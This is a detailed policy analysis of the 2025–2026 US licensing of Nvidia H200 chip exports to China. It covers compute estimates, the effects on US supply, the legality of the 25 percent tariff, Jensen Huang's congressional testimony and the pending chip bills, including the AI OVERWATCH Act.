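The H200 has about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Processing power usually limits how fast a company can train a model, and bandwidth usually limits how fast it can run one. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software malfunctions more often, according to IFP.

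The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the ratio at 13, but only its H200 figure assumes a shortcut that lets the chip skip some calculations.

Huawei began selling the Ascend 950PR in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places it between the H100 and the H200, but also reports that it has less processing power and bandwidth than the H200. Since the H100 and H200 have the same processing power, the 950PR has less than the H100 too. That supports Feith, who told the senators that the 950PR still lagged behind the H100, a chip from 2022. According to Huawei's own plans, it will not have a chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

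### Does the H200's age make it harmless?

The administration defends the sales partly by noting that the H200 is a generation old. But the House Select Committee on the CCP had pointed out that total computing power matters more than the quality of each chip, which makes the cost of that computing power important. IFP estimated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50 percent more, and the Chinese government might pay part of the difference.

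Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 for running models. IFP calculated that most of this advantage comes from the conditions of the comparison. Nvidia let the Blackwell chips use four-bit numbers while the H200 used eight-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of 2. It also linked the Blackwell chips in a much better network, which accounts for another factor of 3.5. The newer chips cost more, and comparing performance per dollar instead of per chip accounts for a factor of about 2.5. Dividing 30 by all three factors leaves Blackwell about 1.7 times better per dollar. The networking adjustment is the least certain, because it assumes that Chinese companies could connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Without that assumption, IFP's industry contacts put the H200's disadvantage on large commercial models at 2.5 to 5 times.

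In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. Developers had typically trained leading models on each generation of chips for about four years, so IFP expected the H200 to stay useful for training such models throughout 2026.

That prediction gets weaker with time because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every year. Its Vera Rubin chips were due in late 2026, which would put the H200 two generations behind. The research firm TrendForce expected Washington to keep China one or two generations behind, according to I-Connect007, but TrendForce also noted that the H200 was still better than China's own chips. An H200 delivered in 2026 could therefore help a Chinese developer considerably without letting it match an American company's newest equipment.

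### What would the approved chips add?

If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would amount to about 232,000 B300-equivalents (879,868 × 15,832 ÷ 60,000).

Some of the approved chips were AMD's MI325X, which is more powerful than the H200. The January rule only allows chips with a processing performance below 21,000, so an MI325X counts for less than 0.35 of a B300. Even if all the approved chips were AMD's, the total would be below 308,000 B300-equivalents. But the rule also ties each chip's exports to its American sales, and AMD sold few MI325Xs. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimated that AMD could export only about 29,600. Including that many would add less than 3,000 B300-equivalents to the total, so 232,000 is a fair estimate.

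A realistic estimate of deliveries is about a tenth of the nearly 900,000 chips approved. IFP found that Nvidia had reportedly offered H200s to Chinese buyers for around $27,000 each. At that price, the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from the H200 and related chips in China in its third quarter would pay for about 89,000 chips. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) describes a Reuters report that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which is consistent with this estimate.

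IFP predicted in October 2025 that Huawei would make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 and that American companies would produce 6.89 million, including chips they design that are made abroad. To estimate each country's share, IFP assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips, or about 5.17 million B300-equivalents, and that all Chinese chipmakers together would produce 167,000. The table adds the H200s to China's side and leaves everything else unchanged.

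| | No H200s | A tenth delivered | All delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300-equivalents gained by China | 0 | 23,000 | 232,000 |
| Compared with Huawei's 2026 output | – | 15–37 percent | 1.5–3.7 times |
| Compared with US production | – | 0.3 percent | 3.4 percent |
| US lead in new compute, without smuggling | 31 times | 27 times | 13 times |
| US lead in new compute, with smuggling | 11.7 times | 11.1 times | 7.7 times |

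The last row uses IFP's assumption that smugglers take 276,000 B300-equivalents to China in 2026, which is the more realistic of the two assumptions. The effect is smaller here because H200s matter less if China already has more chips. Delivering every approved chip would cut the American lead by about a third, and delivering a tenth of them would cut it by about 5 percent.

Both versions assume that Nvidia fills the Chinese orders without reducing supply to American buyers and that Chinese companies still buy everything Huawei can make. They also leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting those chips would make the H200s' contribution smaller still.

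The estimate also depends on the precision used to compare the chips. The B300's score of 60,000 is for four-bit calculations, which developers were only beginning to use when IFP wrote. With eight-bit calculations, an H200 is worth 0.44 of a B300, and all the approved chips together would equal about 387,000 B300s, still less than 6 percent of American production. The comparison with Huawei would stay the same, because its chips gain by the same proportion as the H200.

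IFP's most alarming forecast, made in December 2025, was that unlimited H200 exports would reduce the American lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending mainly on how much China bought. That forecast no longer applies, because BIS then limited exports of each chip to half its American sales. IFP calculated that this limit would allow between 817,000 and one million chips, so BIS had already approved close to the maximum by May. The limit is unlikely to rise much, because American customers began switching to newer chips in early 2025 and their total purchases of H200s have largely leveled off, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026).

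National totals don't show how much computing power a single company could get. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips. If all were H200s, they would have provided a little more than half the eight-bit computing power that Colossus, the giant data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, had in June 2025. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s would have less than 4 percent of what Colossus had then.

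Whether a 5 percent reduction matters depends on the goal of the controls. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the license approvals, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that American policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible". By that standard, every H200 delivered is a loss, however small. If the goal were only to stay comfortably ahead, the US could accept the 2026 deliveries, and perhaps even the full licensed amount.

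### How short of chips is China?

Leading Chinese developers have themselves described the shortage. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said at Tsinghua University in Beijing on January 10, 2026, that China had at most a 20 percent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years because it is short of compute. Tang Jie, the chief scientist at Zhipu AI, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, called production capacity "the main bottleneck". FDD (2026) cited all three remarks in testimony for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

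These statements are useful because the speakers buy and use the chips, and two of them work for companies that received H200 approvals. They might exaggerate the shortage to win more government support, but they also have commercial reasons to sound confident. Yao was talking about China's ability to manufacture chips, so H200s would relieve the shortage he described without fixing its cause.

Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also by McGuire, assumes Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, well above most estimates, and still finds that they would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

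Memory is a major constraint on China's AI chip production. CXMT, China's main producer of high-bandwidth memory, was on course to make enough in 2026 for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents, according to IFP. Huawei had stockpiled Korean memory before Washington restricted it, and as of October 2025, every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts were known to have taken apart contained foreign memory and a processor made in Taiwan. Making more processors in China would not help Huawei much if it ran out of memory to go with them.

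Huawei's sales forecast offers a check on these predictions. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. IFP's price comparisons imply that a 910C costs about $26,000. At that price, Huawei would sell about 460,000 chips, or 92,000 B300-equivalents, near the middle of IFP's range. The estimate is crude because Huawei also sells the 950PR and complete systems, but it gives no sign that IFP badly underestimated Huawei.

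China also has a large supply of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents. Because an H200 has the same processing power as an H100, delivering every approved chip would have increased that total by about 44 percent, and delivering a tenth of them by a little over 4 percent.

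FDD (2026) argues that even limited sales help China's AI industry and military by narrowing the quality gap between Chinese and American chips. This is true for the companies that get H200s, since the H200 is better than anything they can buy from Huawei. But some of these companies were already using smuggled or rented American chips that were as good or better, and a few thousand H200s do not give a company as much computing power as its largest American competitors have.

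### Do Chinese orders take chips away from American companies?

Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in December 2025 that selling chips to China would leave fewer for Americans, and McGuire has made the same argument. If they are right, the sales would shrink the American lead both by adding to China's computing power and by reducing that of the United States. TechInsights agreed that new Chinese demand would compete directly with Nvidia's existing customers. The effect on American supply depends largely on whether Nvidia sells H200s it already has or makes new ones.

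In late 2025 Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting them would deprive American buyers, who had largely moved on to Blackwell. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

But American companies still had some interest in the H200. The typical price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, although older chips usually get cheaper. Some American companies might also have bought the stock at the $27,000 that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers, since online prices in the United States ranged from about $30,000 to $34,000. Others reportedly paid as little as $17,000. Only Nvidia and its customers know whether anyone in the United States wanted those chips at the Chinese price and couldn't get them.

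Making new H200s, by contrast, could reduce the memory available for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that uses the same type of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so when memory is the limiting factor, each new H200 uses the memory for three-quarters of a B200. That fraction of a B200 has about 1.7 times the eight-bit processing power of an H200, so the United States would lose more computing power than China gained.

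SK Hynix, the largest producer of high-bandwidth memory, said its 2026 capacity was "essentially sold out", and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, was also short of capacity for making the processors and joining them to the memory. It makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes on much of the same equipment.

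Nvidia's own decisions are the best evidence of the tradeoff between making chips for China and making them for American customers. Between early January and early March 2026, it made about 250,000 H200s for China. If memory was the only limit, it could have made up to 187,500 B200s instead, and it used that capacity whether or not the H200s ever reached China. Then, while Beijing delayed, Nvidia reportedly moved the manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American customers.

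IFP describes such figures as the maximum possible loss. Nvidia could have obtained extra memory, and the American company Amkor was reportedly handling most of the packaging of H200s for China, which would have taken some pressure off TSMC. Some of the B200s counted as lost might also only have been delayed.

Warren and Kim's argument is therefore strong for newly made chips but weak for those already in stock. Filling every license would have required 150,000 to 180,000 H200s beyond the original 700,000. But Nvidia had several times as many in stock as the roughly 89,000 that seem to have been delivered. BIS could in principle have used the supply conditions in its January rule to allow sales from stock and refuse any that needed new production, but it did not explain in the rule how it would tell the two apart.

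### Would the sales keep China dependent on Nvidia?

Supporters of the sales argue that keeping Nvidia out of China helps Huawei more than it hurts Chinese AI companies. The Trump administration, led on this issue by White House adviser David Sacks, said selling advanced chips would discourage Huawei and others from working harder to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy". Huang has long argued that the United States is better off if Chinese developers build on American technology.

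The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, makes the case more fully in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argues that exports take money from Chinese competitors, help American companies pay for research into new chips, and keep leading Chinese developers reliant on American technology.

The first part of this argument depends on Huawei losing a sale when Nvidia gains one. That is doubtful while Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. If Alibaba buys an H200, another Chinese company will probably buy the Ascend that Alibaba would have taken. The sale could hurt Huawei once it can produce more chips, but the H200 will be old by then.

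ITIF's point about research money is sound in principle, but the amounts in 2026 were small. The $2.4 billion from China was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported that quarter. Nvidia did not need H200 sales to China to fund its next generation of chips.

The argument about reliance on Nvidia is more persuasive because it concerns software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software, and switching to Huawei means adapting those programs and testing them again. Each developer that switches also helps Huawei find and fix faults. Cutting off Nvidia's chips could therefore push China's best engineers to improve Huawei's software, which they might not bother to do if they could buy H200s. IFP considers this plausible but thinks it is too late to prevent, because Beijing is already pushing developers toward Huawei.

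DeepSeek is the clearest example. According to IFP, the Chinese government had DeepSeek work with Huawei even though the company owned Nvidia H800s and could rent Blackwell chips, and it failed to complete a training run as a result. The failure suggests developers still had good reason to prefer Nvidia in 2025. But having Nvidia's chips did not spare DeepSeek from working with Huawei, so selling it H200s might not have either. IFP adds that better software would help Huawei little if it could not make enough chips.

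Supporters of the sales could fairly reply that nobody has properly tested their argument, because so few H200s arrived. Beijing was a large part of the reason. Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 in 2025 and held back the much better H200 in 2026. IFP had expected such restrictions to be short-lived and predicted that Chinese companies would buy the H200 in large numbers, so it too misjudged how much Beijing would put up with to protect its own chipmakers.

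Beijing's reluctance complicates both sides' arguments. It suggests that Chinese officials saw H200s as a danger to Huawei, since they had little reason to discourage purchases that would only have helped China. Feith told senators that Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or that Chinese companies might already have been getting better chips through smuggling, cloud rentals and purchases abroad. All three explanations could be true, and public evidence does not show how much each one mattered.

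China was becoming less dependent on Nvidia. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years, from 66 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein cited American restrictions and pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Washington could remove the restrictions by granting licenses, but that would not remove the pressure to buy domestic chips.

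Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that after Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said in November that the company's forecasts included no revenue from licensed Hopper chips there.

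## Why does the government take 25 percent of the sales, and why do Democrats object?

The Trump administration collects the 25 percent from Nvidia as an import tariff when H200s enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bans fees for export licenses. Democrats object that the president is selling exceptions to a security policy, and Jensen Huang's sworn account of bargaining with Trump over the rate gives them some support. They have less evidence that the H200 was part of a trade deal, or that Nvidia's money bought the decision.

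### How the charge works

Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, in a proclamation titled *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The tariff and the BIS rule on H200 licenses both took effect the next day. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

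The chips are made in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring those licensed for sale to China to the United States first because BIS requires an American laboratory to test each shipment. Customs charges 25 percent of the chips' value when they enter, and Nvidia can export them to China after the test. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but Trump ruled that out for these chips.

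The tariff covers very few products. The proclamation sets two narrow ranges of processing performance and memory bandwidth, one of which fits the H200 and the other AMD's MI325X. The H100's memory is too slow to qualify, and Blackwell chips are too powerful. Trump also exempted chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and government, and allowed the Commerce secretary to add other uses. The law firm White & Case says in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the tariff applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States".

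The proclamation exempts American data centers from the tariff, but only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A smaller one might have to pay the tariff on H200s unless it qualified for another exemption.

Reuters' sources said each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. At the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, a sale of that size would be worth $2.025 billion. The government's share would be a duty of about $506 million, or $6,750 a chip, assuming that customs values the chips at the sale price. If Nvidia could not raise its price to cover the duty, it would keep $20,250 per chip before its other costs.

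The government would have collected up to $600 million from the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in China from the H200 and related chips in its third quarter. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that BIS had approved nearly 580,000 H200s, which would leave about 300,000 of the approved chips for AMD. Selling all of those H200s at $27,000 each would have produced about $3.9 billion in duty.

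### The 15 percent deal for the H20

The administration first tried a simpler arrangement, agreeing in August 2025 to license Nvidia's weaker H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue from China. Trump explained that he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something", according to Dong (2026) in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*.

The White House said at the time that it was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics, Tom's Hardware reported. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could imagine similar deals in other industries, according to Reason (2025).

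Two legal provisions were obstacles to the 25 percent payment. The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export license application. Several former officials cited the second provision to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and a BIS official noted that the licenses did not mention the payment. The omission may have been an attempt to keep the payment separate from the licenses, but Trump had already linked them in public.

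The government can charge exporters for services like the use of a port, but a share of revenue is not that kind of fee. A law professor at Case Western told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how to describe the payment as anything but a tax. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thought the deal was probably unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

By December, officials were looking for a way to take a share of H200 sales that would not look like an export tax, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Asianet Newsable. The tariff gave them a statute to rely on.

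| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 15 percent of revenue | 25 percent of import value |
| Route | Taiwan to China | Taiwan to China through the United States |
| Basis for the charge | Agreement with the company | Proclamation under Section 232 |
| Exported from the United States? | Arguably not | Yes |

Nvidia could ship H20s directly from Taiwan, so the government could argue that they were never "exported from any State". Dong notes that the Supreme Court has not settled whether that argument works. The government can't make it for the H200, which ships from the United States.

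### Would the tariff survive in court?

Lawyers have raised serious doubts about the tariff, but no court had ruled on it when the Congressional Research Service analyzed the arrangement in March 2026. Section 232 is a better basis for a tariff than the law on economic emergencies, which the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 did not authorize Trump's tariffs. The Court contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

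This tariff may not adjust imports at all. Trump justified it by citing American dependence on foreign chips, yet he exempted most chips that Americans would use. Most of the chips it does affect would enter the United States only because BIS requires testing there. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" instead of the reverse. The timing also looks bad for the administration. Howard Lutnick gave Trump the report behind the tariff on December 22, two weeks after Trump had announced that the government would get 25 percent.

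Defenders could reply that the tariff might apply to some chips for American use and that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs. The government could use similar arguments to deny that the tariff is a fee "in connection with" a license. No court appears to have interpreted that phrase in the export control law, so this part of the dispute is hard to predict.

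The Export Clause may be the greater danger. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened the process of exporting, even though neither taxed the goods themselves. A tariff on chips that enter the country only so that Nvidia can export them looks similar. The government's best answer is that it charges the tariff on arrival, whether or not the chips later leave.

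Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, is confident that the charge is illegal. She makes a good case that courts should judge a tax by what it does rather than what it is called, but a favorable ruling would also require a plaintiff with the right to sue. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the administration could respond to a defeat by refusing the licenses.

Dong suggests several other possible plaintiffs, including American customers whose orders might be delayed and AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers. But the licenses would harm them more than the payment does, so striking down the payment would help them only if the administration then stopped issuing licenses, as Dong argues it might. California has a more direct argument, because the payment reduces the Nvidia profits that the state can tax.

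Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, citing the ban on license fees. They asked the court for access to company records, not for an end to the arrangement.

### Beijing's suspicion of the detour

Sending the chips through the United States also added to Beijing's fear of tampering, which Reuters' sources had described. The chips would be in American custody just before delivery, and Chinese officials would have had trouble proving that no one had altered them. There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with the chips.

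A laboratory in Taiwan could have measured the chips' performance just as well, but then the government would have had no import to tax. According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the American security review exists so that the government can collect its share. If so, the administration gave Beijing another reason to refuse the chips because it wanted to make money from their sale.

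### Was the administration selling security policy?

Democrats made this accusation as soon as the H20 deal became public. Raja Krishnamoorthi said the payment signaled to China and American allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily, and asked what legal authority allowed it. House members quoted both the Export Clause and the ban on license fees in a letter of September 11, 2025, published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025). They also worried that cabinet officials were talking about extending the arrangement to other companies.

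At first, their evidence was mainly the deal itself and officials' statements about it. Huang added more on December 1, 2026, in a sworn interview with two House committees, which published it as *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). He said that Trump "started at 50 percent" for the H200. Cameron reports that Huang suggested 15 percent and accepted 25 when Trump decided on it.

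That account makes it hard to argue that a security assessment determined the rate. Taking 25 percent of a chip's price instead of 15 does not make the chip any safer in China. But the government could have decided that the sales were safe enough and then asked for as much money as it could get. The administration assured Nvidia of H20 licenses in July 2025, a month before the payment became public, so money was probably not its only reason for reversing its policy.

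The committee interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. Gregory Meeks went further afterward, saying that Teter had objected to the H20 payment and that Trump then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). Meeks was interpreting a closed interview, and lawyers seeking a lawful way to collect the money might have designed the same route.

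Huang said Trump saw the H200 sales as an "opportunity for the United States". BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang called the demand for a share unusual but said Nvidia would comply with one that went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation under a statute, a more formal procedure than the one used for the H20 deal. The tariff and the H20 deal both covered AMD as well as Nvidia.

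### Were the chips part of a trade deal?

Democrats' evidence that the administration bargains with export controls is much stronger for the H20 than for the H200. Lutnick and Bessent had openly linked the H20 restrictions to trade talks, which supported Krishnamoorthi's complaint to the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either."

For the H200, the public evidence is mostly the timing of events. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in the fall of 2025. Bloomberg reported on November 21 that the administration was considering H200 sales, according to a timeline in Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), and Trump approved them on December 8. The approvals for individual companies became public during the Beijing summit in May.

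No published agreement appears to make the H200 a condition of the truce. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips also weakens the theory that China bargained for them, since governments usually want what they bargain for. Trump could still have offered the sales as a goodwill gesture, or Chinese negotiators might have wanted Blackwell chips and received the H200 instead.

### Did Nvidia's access to Trump shape the decision?

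Huang had unusual access to Trump. He told reporters in October 2025 that Trump called him at night, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO 'proud and delighted' to support Trump ballroom* (2025). He also met Trump on December 3, five days before the H200 announcement, as Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*.

Nvidia's donation to Trump's White House ballroom raises harder questions, because Huang knew that Trump would decide whether the company could sell Blackwell chips in China. He said so in October 2025. Huang testified that someone from the White House contacted a member of his team that same month and "presented options of what other people have done", Novaknown reports. Nvidia's board chose the highest option, $25 million, and asked for anonymity.

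Meeks emphasized in *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) that the donation came shortly before the administration allowed the sales. According to Novaknown, he also said that Trump himself had asked for the money, but in the transcript Huang said the request had not come from Trump personally.

Huang said there was "no relationship" between the donation and the decision. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo said the company's support for the country was "independent of any business interests", and a spokesperson for Trump said, "He can't be bought." A leaked spreadsheet listed 67 donations worth $333 million, and some other donors gave as much as Nvidia.

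The amounts don't establish whether the donation helped Nvidia. Nvidia could earn $25 million in revenue from about 930 H200s, so the donation was tiny compared with what it stood to gain. But two months later Trump asked for half of its sales, and Nvidia ended up with a higher rate than it had accepted for the H20. If the donation helped, it helped Nvidia get permission to sell, not a favorable rate.

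Investigators may have trouble learning more. Meeks said Huang admitted to regularly deleting his text messages, which probably included some with the president. Huang promised to keep his messages in future. White House lawyers had urged Huang to be "thoughtful" in his answers. Meeks called this an attempt to restrict Huang's testimony, but Huang's lawyer told the committees that the White House had not instructed him to withhold information.

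Two days later, Huang said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. That understates Nvidia's role, since Huang had bargained with Trump over the charge and Teter had relayed Chinese buyers' edits to the draft license conditions. This is evidence that Nvidia influenced the terms of the sales, but not that it paid for the decision to allow them.

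## What could Congress do about the licenses, and what has it done?

Congress has no vote on individual export licenses under current law, so the Democrats who objected in May 2026 could not stop an H200 sale themselves. By early December they had far more help. A Republican-led Senate committee was questioning Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick, and leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, though none was law yet. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals most directly with the H200, would delay new licenses and give Congress a chance to block them, but would not explicitly ban the chip.

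### What the minority could do on its own

Any member can write to a cabinet secretary, but the secretary does not have to answer. Chris Coons asked Lutnick in the spring how many chips were licensed, and the public learned the number only when a House committee released it in November.

Hearings are harder to ignore, but the majority party controls them. Huang declined when Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invited him to a hearing in June, but he came after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked for his testimony in November. Scott had warned that the committee was "prepared to use all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas", according to Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*.

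A cabinet secretary can resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege. If Congress votes to hold the secretary in contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

The Export Control Reform Act gives the minority one real power, access to licensing information. BIS must provide it when either the chairman or the ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction asks. That is presumably how Warren and Gregory Meeks were able to read an H200 license in March. But they could not reveal confidential details unless the full committee decided that secrecy was contrary to the national interest, and Democrats lacked the votes to decide that alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, took that step in November. Publishing the details did not change any license, but it let outsiders check quantities and buyers for the first time.

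Congress can also cut a department's budget or take away its powers. Some lawmakers have raised both possibilities for Lutnick's Commerce Department, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Congress has taken export powers from the department before. The defense bill for fiscal year 1999 moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of concerns about technology reaching China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites this move in arguing that Congress may restrict chip exports too. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and presidents control most exports under laws that Congress has passed.

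### Bills that would change an H200 license

| Bill | Main sponsors | Effect on an H200 license | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks, Republican of Indiana | American customers would have first claim on the chips | Negotiators dropped it from last year's defense bill; not law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast in the House; Banks and Warren in the Senate | Commerce would have to notify Congress 30 days before approval | Leaders have agreed to add it to the defense bill; not law |
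| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Republican of Arkansas | Commerce would require location tracking or inventory monitoring abroad | Leaders have agreed to add it to the defense bill; not law |

Senator Jim Banks designed the GAIN AI Act to give American firms a "right of first refusal" on advanced chips. The act would have barred companies from exporting these chips to China while American buyers had unmet demand, according to his office's *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). That would have addressed Warren and Andy Kim's complaint that Chinese orders would leave fewer chips for Americans. The Senate passed the measure in 2025, but negotiators removed it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

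BIS then used a similar idea in its January rule, which requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. The GAIN AI Act would therefore change less about an H200 license now than when Banks proposed it. The main difference is that BIS could not rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own rule.

### What AI OVERWATCH would do

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, eight days after BIS issued its rule. Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30 with two other Republicans, Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and three Democrats, Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. Reuters reported which companies had won approval two weeks later, so the sponsors were responding to the policy and not to the list of buyers.

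The bill sorts chips by total processing performance, the measure BIS uses. A data-center chip at 4,800 or above is "covered", and Congress must receive advance notice of each license. A chip at 21,000 or above is "restricted", and under the House version BIS must refuse to license it for China. The H200 is rated at 15,832, so it is covered but not restricted, as is AMD's MI325X.

A chip that first goes on the market after January 1, 2026 is restricted at only 4,800. Nvidia could therefore keep seeking licenses for the H200, but not for a new chip with the same performance. The sponsors wanted to prevent another chip like the H20.

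The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in the version Banks introduced in April, would require BIS to send two congressional committees a copy of each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days during most of the summer. BIS would also have to identify the buyer, state the quantity and sign several certifications, two of which would be difficult to make for the H200.

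One requirement is that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS would have to certify that the US government has no information to the contrary. The Pentagon has put Tencent and Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, so BIS would need to explain why the Pentagon's reasons for listing them did not count as such information. Unlisted buyers such as ByteDance would be easier to certify, unless the intelligence agencies had evidence that they support those capabilities.

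BIS would also have to certify that the license would not harm the American advantage in total installed processing power. Each H200 installed in a Chinese data center narrows that advantage slightly. BIS could argue that a few thousand chips make no practical difference, but that argument would be harder to make for the 75,000 it approved for Alibaba. On a strict reading, the April bill comes close to an implicit ban on H200 sales.

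The April bill would also cancel every existing license for covered chips. Only about a tenth of the 879,868 approved chips seem to have reached China, so sellers would lose permission to ship the remaining 790,000 or so. BIS would then have to reject all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. If the department delivered the plan on the day the bill became law, BIS could accept applications two weeks later and approve the first 30 days after that. The gap without licenses would therefore last at least about six weeks, and how much longer would depend on when the administration chose to finish the plan.

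In the House version, Congress could use the 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking a sale. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill borrows this procedure from the law on arms sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions under that law since the 1970s and have never stopped a sale. Democrats would be unlikely to do better against a president who wanted the H200 sold.

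The notice might still be useful. For arms sales, the State Department sends Congress a confidential warning, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally waits if the chairman or ranking member of a responsible committee objects. A similar practice for chips would give even a minority party some influence over licenses. But the State Department developed its practice over decades, and the Commerce Department might not adopt a similar one.

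### Resistance, and a milder version

The White House did not like Mast's bill. When someone on social media described it as an attack on the president's authority, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied, "Correct." Shortly before the January vote, about a dozen conservative influencers criticized the bill within two days in very similar words, and two of them made the same typing error. Mast blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions", but nobody has publicly established who organized the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to them.

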